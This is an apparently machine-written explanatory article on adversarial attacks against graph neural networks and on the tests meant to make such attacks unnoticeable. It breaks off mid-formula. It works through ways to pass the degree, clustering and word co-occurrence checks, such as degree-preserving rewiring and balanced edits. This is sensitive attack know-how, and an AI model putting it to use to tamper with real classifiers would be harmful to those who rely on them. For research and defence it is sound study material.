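# Unnoticeability and semantic preservation in adversarial attacks on graphs

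## Graphs, node classification and the problem of a small change

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has stayed the same. Much of the early work dealt with images, where an attacker shifts pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see. Since 2018 researchers have also studied adversarial examples on graphs, such as networks of friendships, payments, proteins or scientific papers, where the attacker adds or deletes connections. The models under attack are graph neural networks (GNNs), which classify nodes or whole graphs by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. In an image attack, the change has to escape notice (unnoticeability) and leave the correct answer the same (semantic preservation). People can check both by looking at the image, but they can't do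 this for a graph of thousands of nodes, so researchers have had to find substitutes.

### A citation network as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In an attributed graph, each node also has a list of features. Two matrices represent an attributed graph. The adjacency matrix $A$ has entry $A_{ij} = 1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise, and the feature matrix $X$ has one row of features per node.

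The standard example is Cora, a citation network of 2,708 machine-learning papers. Each paper is a node and each citation an edge, and a node's features record which of 1,433 words the paper contains. Every paper belongs to one of seven classes, which *Graph Signal Processing -- Part III* (2020) lists as case based, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, reinforcement learning, rule learning and theory. Node classification is the task of predicting every paper's class from the labels of a few. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) gave their model 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all. They also gave it the words of every paper and 5,429 citation links, whose direction they ignored.

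Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is still the usual victim in attack studies. One layer of it computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the current description of every node, starting with the features $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $\tilde A$ is $A$ with an edge from each node to itself, so that a node keeps some of its own information. $\tilde D$ contains the row sums of $\tilde A$, and dividing by their square roots stops well-connected nodes from dominating the rest. Training sets the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Without the weights and $\sigma$, the rule is a weighted average over a node and its neighbours. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, used a plain average instead, which is easier to follow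 by hand, and described the two rules as nearly equivalent.

A small example has five papers, A to E, and one feature, which records whether a paper contains the word "bayesian". Papers A, B and C are about probabilistic methods, and A is linked to B and C. Papers D and E are about genetic algorithms and are linked to each other. B and C contain the word, but A does not. An attacker adds one edge between A and D. The table shows each paper's average after one and two rounds of averaging, as in a two-layer network.

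| Paper | Word present | Round 1, before | Round 1, after | Round 2, before | Round 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| E | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A classifier that labels a paper "probabilistic methods" whenever its final value exceeds 0.4 classifies all five papers correctly before the attack but misclassifies A afterwards. The values of B and C also fall, although their edges are unchanged, because they receive A's altered average in the second round.

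The effect is smaller when a node already has many neighbours. If a node with $d$ neighbours has average $m$, adding a neighbour with value $x$ changes the average to $m + (x-m)/(d+2)$. With two neighbours, as for A, the average moves a quarter of the way towards $x$, and with a hundred it moves less than one per cent of the way.

Averaging over neighbours helps on Cora because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. This tendency of connected nodes to share a class or have similar features is called homophily. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) compares several ways to measure it. The simplest is edge homophily, the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. In the five-paper graph, it falls from 3/3 before the attack to 3/4 after it. Edge homophily also depends on class sizes. On a randomly wired graph with two classes, it is 0.5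 if the classes are equally large and about 0.96 if one holds 98 per cent of the nodes, even though the links are unrelated to class in both cases. In some graphs, connected nodes tend to belong to different classes. In a supply network, for example, suppliers connect to manufacturers and seldom to other suppliers. On a homophilic graph, attackers exploit the fact that a link to a paper of another class counts as evidence against the old label.

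### Where and when the attacker acts

The vocabulary for attacks on node classification comes largely from *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), which introduced an attack called Nettack. The paper distinguishes the target, the node whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the nodes the attacker can manipulate. In a direct attack, the attacker edits the target itself. In an influencer attack, the attacker edits only other nodes, which affect the target through the averaging, as happened in a small way to B and C. A fraudster who has hijacked a few accounts, but not the one whose rating matters, is limited to an influencer attack. Influencer attacks are weaker. On Cora, a GCN classified 90 per cent of the target papers correctly on the clean graph, 1 per cent after direct attacks, and 67 per cent after attacks through five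 of the target's neighbours.

An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the weights are fixed, while a poisoning attack changes it before training, so that the model learns from the altered graph. Poisoning is harder to compute because measuring the effect of each candidate edit would in principle require retraining the model. Zügner and colleagues avoided this by choosing edits to attack a simplified linear model, then training the real model on the altered graph.

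A separate distinction is whether the test nodes are present during training. In the transductive setting, the training graph includes the test nodes but not their labels. Kipf and Welling's experiment was transductive, since the model had the words and links of every paper but not most of the labels. In the inductive setting, the test nodes arrive after training, as a paper published next year would. Hamilton and colleagues built their method for such cases, including new posts on Reddit. Poisoning fits the transductive setting naturally because the model trains on the same graph whose nodes the attacker wants misclassified.

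### Counting edits

An attacker free to redraw the whole graph could produce any prediction, so every study needs a limit. The usual one counts edits. For an undirected graph a global budget $\Delta$ requires

$$\sum_{u<v} |A'_{uv} - A_{uv}| \le \Delta,$$

where $A'$ is the changed adjacency matrix. Each added or deleted edge contributes 1. Mathematicians call such a count of changed entries the $\ell_0$ norm (strictly a pseudonorm), and Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, describe it as the de facto standard of the field. Some studies, Zügner and colleagues' among them, also add changed features to the sum.

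A local budget instead limits the changes at each node $i$, so that $\sum_v |A'_{iv} - A_{iv}| \le \Delta_i$. The new edge between A and D uses one unit of the global budget and one unit of each endpoint's local budget. A study may impose either limit or both. The choice matters because a global budget alone lets an attacker concentrate every change on a few nodes.

The perturbation set contains every graph that an attacker may produce within the limits, and it grows quickly with the number of changes allowed. On Cora there are 2,707 ways to change one edge at a given paper and more than 3.6 million ways to change two. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) defines a model as robust at a node if its prediction stays the same on every graph in the set, under a global budget and, optionally, a local one. The node's robustness radius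 is the largest global budget at which the model is robust there. Deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete even for a fixed GNN, so most studies run attacks and report how many succeed, although a failed attack proves little about untested graphs.

None of these definitions mentions the correct class. They take for granted that a graph a few edits away still supports the old label.

### Why the image standard does not carry over

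For images, people can check by eye the assumption that a small change is unnoticeable and preserves the label. An attacker can alter every pixel slightly, and the result typically looks the same as the original, so whoever labelled the original would give the altered image the same label.

Zügner and colleagues gave two reasons why graphs offer no such check. Edges are discrete, so an attacker cannot add one per cent of a citation, and people cannot inspect a large graph by eye. A drawing of Cora, a small graph by present standards, would show 2,708 dots and more than five thousand lines. Even a reader who spotted the new line would have to open both papers to judge whether the citation was odd. To address this, Zügner and colleagues added a statistical test on the graph's degrees (a node's degree is its number of edges) and a fixed rule about which features may occur together.

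A further difficulty is that most nodes have few edges. Tang, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks*, plotted the degrees in Cora and three other benchmark graphs and found that each had mostly low-degree nodes and a few hubs. From Kipf and Welling's counts, the average Cora paper has about four links, so a single edit changes a quarter of that paper's links but only a tiny share of the graph's 5,429. If a paper has only one link, deleting it removes the entire neighbourhood. Gosch and colleagues' main objection to edit counts is that a limit that sounds strict still lets an attacker cut many nodes off completely from their original neighbours.

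Single edits do considerable harm in practice. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), six established attacks, allowed one edit per target, made a GCN misclassify 26 to 32 per cent of the targeted Cora papers, all of which it had previously classified correctly. A baseline that needs little computation, choosing edges by degree and features, succeeded on 13 per cent. These were evasion attacks; the six were slightly more effective under poisoning. High-degree nodes were also harder to attack, as the averaging formula suggests.

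GCNs are probably brittle to some extent, but these figures may also include reasonable responses to changed evidence. If a paper had one link and now has two, pointing to different subjects, half of the evidence from its neighbours is new. A careful human who had only the graph might change the label too. The misclassification rate does not distinguish these changes from errors caused by brittleness.

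### Two questions about one change

Work on images often failed to distinguish whether an observer would notice a change from whether the old label is still correct. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between perturbations that a person cannot detect and perturbations that merely preserve the content. In its example of the second kind, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or add a border, which viewers will notice but not mind as long as they can still watch the fight.

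The distinction appeared early in the graph literature but then mostly fell out of use. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) wrote that the attacker aims to fool the classifier without changing the true label, and proposed two ways to enforce this. If a gold-standard classifier is available, it must give the same answer on the original and modified graphs. If not, the attacker may change only a few edges, all within a small neighbourhood. They justified the second rule by arguing that, on a social network, it looks suspicious to add many friends in a short time or to befriend someone with whom one has no friend in common. This is a reason to expect that small, local changes will go unnoticed, but it does not show that they preserve the true label.

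The two answers can combine in any way. For example, a paper P might have an abstract too general to determine its subject and three links, all to papers on probabilistic methods. An observer might know how many links each paper used to have and raise an alarm if any count changes by more than five.

- *Unnoticed, and the label still holds.* The attacker links P to one paper on genetic algorithms. P's count goes from three to four, and three of its four links still point to probabilistic methods. If a GNN changes its prediction here, it has made a mistake.
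- *Unnoticed, but the label no longer holds.* The attacker takes P's three links and three links between pairs of genetic-algorithms papers, and exchanges their endpoints. Every paper keeps exactly the number of links it had, so the observer finds nothing, yet all of P's links now lead to genetic algorithms. Gosch and colleagues use swaps of this kind to show that an unchanged degree distribution does not protect the class.
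- *Noticed, though the label still holds.* Overnight P gains forty links to other papers on probabilistic methods. The alarm goes off, and the old label is better supported than ever.
- *Noticed, and the label no longer holds.* The forty new links go to papers on genetic algorithms instead, and outnumber the old ones by more than thirteen to one.

Semantic content here means the class that the recorded graph supports, because the classifier has only that graph. It changes when another class becomes the correct or most likely one. Tampering with a citation database can therefore change a paper's semantic content without changing what the paper is about. Under this definition, a GNN that switches its prediction to genetic algorithms after the endpoint swap is correct, but an evaluation that counts every changed prediction within the budget treats the switch as a successful attack.

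## Unnoticeability as an unchanged degree distribution

An edit budget limits how much an attacker changes, but a graph within the budget can still look odd. Zügner and colleagues worried about this mainly for well-protected targets, which take many edits to misclassify. Their degree test requires the changed graph to keep nearly the same degree distribution as the original, meaning nearly the same number of nodes with one link, two links, and so on. Networks with very different degree distributions are easy to tell apart, so an attacker who wants to go unnoticed should at least avoid changing the distribution much.

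### The likelihood-ratio test

The test assumes that degrees follow a power law, $p(d) \propto d^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly nodes become rarer as their degree increases. With $\alpha = 2$, nodes with 20 links are a hundredth as common as nodes with two, and with $\alpha = 3$ they are a thousandth as common. *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions* (Bessi, 2015) proposed a way to test whether two lists of whole numbers come from the same power law, and Zügner and colleagues applied it to the degrees before and after an attack.

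The calculation begins with a minimum degree $d_{\min}$, because real data usually follow a power law only at the higher values. Let $n$ be the number of nodes with at least that many links and $R$ the sum of the natural logarithms of their degrees. The estimated exponent is

$$\alpha \approx 1 + \frac{n}{R - n\log(d_{\min} - \tfrac12)},$$

an approximation that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) derived in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. The tester computes it for the original graph, for the changed graph, and for the two lists of degrees pooled together.

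Next comes the log-likelihood, which measures how well a fitted curve accounts for a list of degrees:

$$l = n\log\alpha + n\alpha\log d_{\min} - (\alpha+1)R.$$

The test statistic compares two separate curves with a single shared one:

$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[\,l(\text{original}) + l(\text{changed}) - l(\text{pooled})\,\big].$$

$\Lambda$ is close to zero if one curve fits both lists about as well as two separate curves do. Zügner and colleagues accept a changed graph only if $\Lambda$ is below about 0.004.

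Nettack makes one edit at a time and applies the test before each one. It discards every candidate edge that would bring $\Lambda$ up to the limit, then picks the most damaging of those left. Adding or removing an edge changes only two degrees, so updating $\Lambda$ for a candidate takes a small, fixed amount of work regardless of graph size.

### The sign of the last term

The 2018 paper prints the last term of the log-likelihood as $+(\alpha+1)R$. The plus sign cannot be right, because it would make larger degrees more probable than smaller ones. The error goes back to Bessi, whose likelihood formula implies a minus sign but whose log-likelihood has a plus. Bessi's own calculations must have used a different formula. In one worked example, two samples of 100,000 numbers have estimated exponents of 2.003 and 2.051, and Bessi reports $\Lambda = 149$, but the printed formulas would give about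 $-72$.

In an erratum on the paper's web page, Zügner and colleagues replace the plus with a minus and say they also corrected the code in December 2021. The code therefore seems to have contained the plus until then, and the experiments published in 2018 and 2019 probably used it. DeepRobust, a software library of attacks and defences that adapted the original code, still has the plus in its online documentation.

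Even with the minus sign, the formula does not quite match the estimate that goes into it. Clauset and colleagues write the density as $d^{-\alpha}$, and the log-likelihood that belongs with their estimate is

$$n\log(\alpha-1) + n(\alpha-1)\log(d_{\min}-\tfrac12) - \alpha R.$$

The corrected formula instead uses their $\alpha$ in a curve that falls as $d^{-(\alpha+1)}$. It is nevertheless the current formula, and the calculations below use it unless otherwise stated.

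### A worked example

Suppose a citation graph has 1,400 papers and 2,100 links. Of the papers, 400 have one link, 500 have two, 300 have four and 200 have eight. With $d_{\min} = 2$ the test ignores the first group, so $n = 1{,}000$ and

$$R = 500\log 2 + 300\log 4 + 200\log 8 \approx 1178.35.$$

Subtracting $1000\log 1.5 \approx 405.47$ leaves 772.88, and the exponent is $1 + 1000/772.88 \approx 2.294$.

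An attacker now links two papers that had two links each. Both degrees rise to three, $R$ grows by $2\log(3/2) \approx 0.81$, and the exponent falls to about 2.293. The statistic is 0.00085, well under the limit. A second edge of the same kind raises it to 0.0034, still under the limit, and a third raises it over the limit to 0.0077.

The statistic grows with the square of the change. For small edits that leave $n$ alone,

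$$\Lambda \approx \frac{\kappa\,(\Delta R)^2}{2n},$$

where $\Delta R$ is the change in $R$ and $\kappa$ depends on the degrees and on the version of the formula (here it is about 2.6). Requiring $\Lambda < 0.004$ therefore limits $\Delta R$ to $\sqrt{0.008\,n/\kappa}$, and the permitted number of such edges grows with the square root of the graph's size. The table gives that number for larger graphs with the same mix of degrees.

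| Papers with at least two links | Corrected formula | Formula printed in 2018 | Likelihood matching Clauset and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 21 | 14 | 26 |
| 1,000,000 | 68 | 44 | 85 |

The plus sign makes the test stricter for any minimum degree of two or more, and in this example it cuts the permitted edits by about a third. If the early experiments used it, their attackers worked under a tighter limit than the designers intended, so the error gives no reason to doubt the attacks that succeeded.

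The allowance is a smaller share of all links in a larger graph. Two edges are 0.1 per cent of the links in the small graph, but 68 edges are 0.003 per cent of the links in one a thousand times larger. The limit therefore restricts an attacker whose budget is a percentage of all edges more on a big graph, though it hardly restricts an attacker there who needs four or five edits to get one node misclassified.

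The limit also depends on which papers the edits affect. Because the test uses logarithms, adding an edge between two papers with eight links each changes $R$ less than a third as much as adding one between two papers with two links each. In the small graph, a target's links could triple from two to six, which anyone looking at that paper would see, and the graph would still pass with $\Lambda = 0.0032$ if the four new neighbours had eight links each.

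An attacker can add more edges by using papers with one link. When such a paper gains a second link, it enters the calculation at the lowest possible value and pulls the average down. If the new link goes to a two-link paper, that paper's higher degree pulls the average up, and the two effects nearly cancel. As a result, 22 such edges pass the test, compared with only two of the earlier kind. The attacker can also balance additions against deletions, and rewiring that keeps every node's degree the same leaves $\Lambda$ at exactly zero. The table therefore bounds one kind of edit and is of little use for estimating the total number of edits that would pass.

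### Why the critical value is 0.95

Statisticians usually reject the hypothesis of a common source when the p-value falls below 0.05, which for this test means a $\Lambda$ above 3.84. With that threshold, the attacker in the small graph could add about 70 edges between papers with two links each before failing the test. Zügner and colleagues instead set the critical p-value at 0.95, which gives the limit of 0.004 on $\Lambda$.

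They reasoned that someone looking for tampering most wants to avoid missing it (a type II error). They could not easily compute how often the test would miss a manipulated graph, but misses generally become rarer as false alarms (type I errors) become more common. They therefore chose a cutoff at which the test would flag two samples from the same power law 95 per cent of the time, and concluded that a graph that passes such a strict test has changed unnoticeably.

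They were right that a lower cutoff lets fewer altered graphs through. The figure of 95 per cent is harder to defend, because it comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes $\Lambda$ for two independent samples. But an attacked graph is a copy of the original with a few edits. An untouched copy has $\Lambda = 0$ and always passes, so the test never raises a false alarm on one. The degrees within a graph are not independent either, since every edge adds to the degrees of two nodes. Casiraghi (2021) similarly points out in *The likelihood-ratio test for multi-edge network models* that the usual chi-squared approximation gives the wrong p-values for networks with repeated edges.

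It is also unclear who would run the test. The test requires the original graph, and an observer who has it can find every edit by comparing the two graphs link by link. An observer with only an older snapshot would have to allow for the graph's growth since then. In the small graph, three new citations between two-link papers are enough for the test to flag a change, and a live citation database gains many more than that in a day.

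The limit of 0.004 makes more sense as a strict cap on how far the average log-degree may move. The corresponding p-value is not the probability that anyone would notice the attack.

### What the constraint costs an attacker

The constraint did little to weaken the attack in the 2018 experiments. Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack on Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers, with and without their restrictions, and tracked how close the simplified model came to misclassifying each target. The restricted attack still succeeded. Without the restrictions, $\Lambda$ rose as edits accumulated. The unrestricted runs also dropped the rule about features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the degree test. The attacker's task was also easy, since Nettack needed only about three changes on average to cause a misclassification when it could alter both links and features.

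*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) took on the harder task of lowering a model's accuracy across the whole graph by poisoning. Its attack, usually called Metattack, estimates how each possible edge change would affect the model's error after training, makes the most harmful change, and repeats. Its changes had to pass the same degree test and could not leave any node without links. Changing 5 per cent of the edges raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6 to 24.5 per cent on Cora-ML and from 28.5 to 34.6 per cent on Citeseer, another citation network.

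In an appendix, Zügner and Günnemann repeated the Citeseer attack without the degree test and found that the test had not significantly limited the damage. They concluded that attackers should always apply it, since it makes the changes less noticeable and barely weakens the attack. This is one model on one graph, but the result is surprising because five per cent of Citeseer's 3,757 edges is 188 edits, far more than the worked example would allow if every edit linked two low-degree papers. On Cora-ML about four in five of the edits were insertions, so the attack did not simply balance each new link with a deletion. It probably passed the test because the effects of its edits on the average log-degree largely cancelled.

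Requiring an unchanged degree distribution weakens attacks only slightly, which is a good reason to include the constraint in a benchmark. The small effect also suggests that the constraint does little to protect the model.

Many later studies left out the degree distribution constraint. In DeepRobust it is optional, with a default cutoff of 0.004. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* that, because of computational complexity, researchers commonly limit just the number of changed edges, for example to 5 per cent of all edges. Checking one candidate edge takes little computation, but a global attack may have to consider every pair of nodes, which means almost four million pairs on Cora-ML and about 194 million on PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers.

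### Graphs that do not follow a power law

The test assumes that degrees follow a power law, but many data sets do not fit one. Clauset and colleagues examined a range of data sets that were thought to follow power laws, and found the power law consistent with some and ruled out for others. They also noted that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. Some researchers use more flexible curves. *Beyond the Power Law* (2023), for instance, fits networks with a piecewise power law, whose exponent changes from one range of degrees to the next.

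The test doesn't check whether a power law fits the data. The worked example has no papers with three, five, six or seven links, which is nothing like a power law, yet the calculation still ran. *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (2019) explains that once the minimum is fixed, the fitted exponent depends only on the geometric mean of the data, so data of the wrong shape can produce a very bad fit. Similarly, $\Lambda$ compares two geometric means, so it is zero when they are equal, whatever else differs.

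For example, one graph might have 1,000 nodes with four links each, and another might have 500 nodes with two links and 500 with eight. The geometric mean is four in both, so $\Lambda$ is zero, although the second graph has a quarter more links and its degrees are plainly different. The estimate of the exponent adds a smaller error, because Clauset and colleagues' approximation is accurate only when the minimum degree is fairly large, and here it is two.

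This objection weakens the test more as a way to detect tampering than as a limit on edits. A graph's average log-degree can be worth preserving even if the graph does not follow a power law. But a small $\Lambda$ is poor evidence that the rest of the degree distribution is unchanged.

### Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on degrees and clustering

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not assume that the degrees follow a particular curve. For every degree $d$, it finds the share of nodes with at most $d$ links in each graph, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. A rise at one degree cannot offset a fall at another, as it can in the likelihood-ratio test, and the test counts nodes with one link the same as any others.

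*Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to both degrees and local clustering coefficients. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked. The Structack attack, which needs no features or labels, picks nodes of low centrality, such as those with few links, and connects those that are far apart or otherwise dissimilar in the network. Hussain and colleagues added the clustering test because such nodes seldom have neighbours in common. They called an attack unnoticeable if neither test found a difference at the 0.05 level.

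They tried 13 edit rates between 0.1 and 20 per cent of the graph's edges and recorded the highest rate that went unnoticed. In the table below, Polblogs is a network of political blogs. PGD and MinMax choose edits by gradient-based optimisation using the victim model's parameters. DICE uses the labels to remove edges within classes and add edges between them. The Structack row covers the variants that select nodes by degree.

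| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Polblogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10% | 7.5% | 5% | 10% | 0.4% |
| MinMax | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 5% | 0.4% |
| DICE | 7.5% | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Random additions | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Metattack | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% | not run |
| Structack | 1% | 0.75% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Structack's low rates follow almost entirely from the degree test. For two graphs of $n$ nodes, the test rejects at the 0.05 level once the gap exceeds roughly $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. In the version of Cora that Hussain and colleagues used, which has 2,485 nodes, this threshold is 3.9 per cent, or 95 nodes. Structack adds links to the nodes that have the fewest. If these nodes all start with the same degree, each new edge raises two of them above it, so 47 edges can be added before the test rejects. The tested rate of 0.75 per cent corresponds to 38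 edges and the next rate, 1 per cent, to 50, so 0.75 per cent should be the highest tested rate that passes, which matches the reported result. The same calculation gives the reported rate on the other four graphs. The number of edges allowed again grows with the square root of the graph's size, which is why the percentages on PubMed are so small.

Hussain and colleagues measured accuracy at a 5 per cent edit rate, which exceeds some of these limits. On Cora, Structack's best variants lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.4 to between 78 and 79 per cent, and Metattack lowered it to 76.8 per cent. Both attacks fail the tests at that edit rate, which is nearly seven times Structack's limit. PGD lowered accuracy further, to 75.2 per cent, and passed. On this evidence, an attack can do damage and still pass the tests, but PGD had access to the model's parameters and Structack did not.

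The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes continuous data, in which no two values are equal, but thousands of nodes in a graph may share a degree. Bessi avoided the test because such ties make its p-values approximate. *Beyond the Power Law* simulated a related use of the test, checking whether a fitted piecewise power law was adequate, and found that it rejected about 1 per cent of valid samples when it should have rejected 5 per cent. If the test also rejects too rarely when comparing two graphs, some of the edits that passed it would fail a properly calibrated test. Hussain and colleagues themselves raised the broader limitation that comparing a graph with an earlier version of itself ignores natural growth. They suggested addressing this with models of network growth or data with a date on every edge.

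### Degree assortativity change

Two graphs can have identical degree distributions and still differ in which nodes are linked to which. In some networks, well-connected nodes mostly link to each other, and in others they mostly link to nodes with few connections. The degree assortativity coefficient $r$ measures this as the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge. It runs from $-1$ to 1 and is positive when nodes tend to link to others of similar degree. For an undirected graph,

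$$r = \frac{\sum_{ij} ij\,(M_{ij} - q_i q_j)}{\sigma_q^2},$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the share of edge ends that join a node of degree $i$ to one of degree $j$, $q_i$ is the share belonging to nodes of degree $i$, and $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of the degrees weighted by those shares.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) built a noticeability measure from this coefficient in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*. Their degree assortativity change (DAC) is the average of $|r_G - r_{G'}|/r_G$ over attacks on different target nodes, where $r_G$ and $r_{G'}$ are the coefficients of the original and changed graphs. A smaller value means a less noticeable attack. They computed DAC for Nettack, their own faster attack SGA, and GradArgmax, a gradient-based attack by Dai and colleagues. They used 1,000 targets per graph and allowed each attack as many edits as its target had links.

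| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradArgmax, direct | 0.079 | 0.0029 | 0.0042 | out of memory |
| Nettack, direct | 0.032 | 0.0014 | 0.0013 | not reported |
| SGA, direct | 0.034 | 0.0017 | 0.0018 | 0.0000025 |
| GradArgmax, influencer | 0.017 | 0.0011 | 0.00092 | out of memory |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.016 | 0.00094 | 0.00081 | not reported |
| SGA, influencer | 0.017 | 0.0010 | 0.00087 | 0.0000019 |

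Within each graph, influencer attacks changed assortativity less than direct attacks did, and Nettack changed it least on the three graphs where all the attacks ran. On Reddit, a network of discussion posts with 11.7 million edges, the edits for a single target are a negligible share of the total.

DAC values from different graphs are hard to compare. Nettack's direct attacks score 23 times higher on Citeseer than on Cora, although the two graphs are similar in size and type, probably because DAC divides by $r_G$. If an attack shifts the coefficient by 0.001, DAC is 0.01 for a graph that starts at 0.1 and 0.2 for one that starts at 0.005. For a graph with negative assortativity, the formula as printed gives a negative number, so Li and colleagues presumably divided by the absolute value. They set no threshold, so DAC can rank attacks on the same graph but cannot classify any of them as unnoticed.

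## Unnoticeability in features and between neighbours

An attacker who changes only the words recorded for a paper leaves the graph's edges unchanged, so tests on degrees, clustering and assortativity do not detect the attack. To detect it, an observer must check whether the paper's words still fit together and whether they still resemble those of its neighbours.

### The feature co-occurrence test

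Zügner and colleagues used a fixed rule for words. They decided against requiring each word to stay about as common as before, as they had done with degrees, because this would miss odd combinations. If two words that have never appeared in the same paper appear together once, the count of each barely changes, but a reader may well notice. A statistical test of combinations would need a model of how all the words vary together, which they considered intractable.

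The rule relies on a second graph, whose nodes are words. Two words share an edge if at least one paper in the original data contains both, and a word's co-occurrence degree $d_j$ is the number of other words it has appeared with. To judge whether word $i$ would look out of place in paper $u$, imagine a walker who starts at a randomly chosen word of the paper and takes one random step in the word graph. The walker lands on $i$ with probability

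$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j},$$

where $S_u$ is the set of words originally in the paper and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ have appeared together and 0 otherwise. The probability is highest for a word that has appeared with every word in $S_u$. An attacker may add $i$ only if its probability exceeds half of that maximum.

Suppose a paper contains two words, "bayesian" with a co-occurrence degree of 4 and "model" with a degree of 10. The maximum score is $\tfrac12(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{10}) = 0.175$, and the threshold is half of that, 0.0875. A new word that has appeared with "bayesian" but not "model" scores $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 = 0.125$ and passes, while one that has appeared with "model" but not "bayesian" scores 0.05 and fails. This is intended, because a word like "model" appears alongside almost any other word, so co-occurring with it is weak evidence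 that a new word belongs in the paper.

The factor $1/|S_u|$ cancels from the comparison. Each original word has weight $1/d_j$, and a new word passes if the original words it has appeared with hold more than half of the total weight. In the example, "bayesian" has 0.25 of the total 0.35, so it alone decides whether a new word passes. The word that passed has never appeared with "model", so adding it creates a pair that is new to the data, which Zügner and colleagues wanted to prevent. The rule also compares new words only with the original ones, so an attacker can add two words that each pass but have never appeared together.

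In other cases the rule is too strict. For example, a paper might have 20 words, of which 19 have a co-occurrence degree of 400 and one appears in no other paper. That word co-occurs only with the other 19, so its weight is 1/19, or about 0.053, which is more than the other words' combined 0.0475. No word outside the paper has appeared with it, so the attacker cannot add any word. Data sets that drop rare words beforehand avoid the problem.

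An attacker may always delete words, because a deletion cannot create a new word pair. But a deletion can remove the best clue to a paper's subject, as when a paper loses "bayesian" and keeps "model". Only the edit budget stops an attacker from deleting every word that indicates the subject of a short text.

Zügner and colleagues listed the ten words that their attack changed most often in each of three Cora-ML classes, with and without the test. The table gives the first four words in each list and how many times each originally occurred in that class.

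| Class of the target | With the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | probabilistic (25), probability (38), bayesian (28), inference (27) | efforts (2), david (0), averages (2), accomplished (3) |
| Theory | driven (3), increase (8), heuristic (4), approach (56) | designer (0), assist (0), disjunctive (7), interface (1) |
| Probabilistic models | difference (2), solve (3), previously (12), control (16) | calls (1), chemical (0), unseen (1), corporation (3) |

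Over the full lists, the words chosen with the test had occurred an average of 22, 12 and 7 times in the three classes, while those chosen without it averaged 4, 1 and 1. Eleven of the 30 words chosen without the test had never occurred in the class, whereas all of those chosen with it had, so the test clearly does exclude words like "david".

With the test applied, eight of the ten words in the neural-networks list are probability terms, and Cora-ML has a class for probabilistic models. The list does not separate additions from deletions, but most of these edits were presumably additions. Adding "bayesian" and "inference" to a paper on neural networks looks natural, but it is also real evidence that the paper belongs to the probabilistic-models class. The test therefore makes the edit harder to notice without protecting the paper's semantic content.

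The test works only for features that are either present or absent. Reddit posts, for example, are usually represented by averaged word vectors, in which nearly every entry is non-zero. No feature is ever newly present, so the test sets no limit on how far a value may move. The test also doesn't account for word order or meaning. A paper arguing that neural networks beat Bayesian models and one arguing the reverse can have identical features, and a set of words can pass even if no sensible abstract would contain it.

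### Comparing a node with its neighbours

A node that the attacker creates has no original words, so the co-occurrence test has no starting point. In a graph injection attack, the attacker adds such nodes, chooses their features and links, and leaves the existing nodes and edges unchanged. Many researchers regard injection as the more realistic threat because opening fake accounts is usually easier than hijacking real ones.

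Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, proposed comparing each node with its neighbours instead. Their node-centric homophily is

$$h_u = \frac{r_u \cdot X_u}{\lVert r_u\rVert\,\lVert X_u\rVert}, \qquad r_u = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u}} \sum_{j \in \mathcal N(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j}},$$

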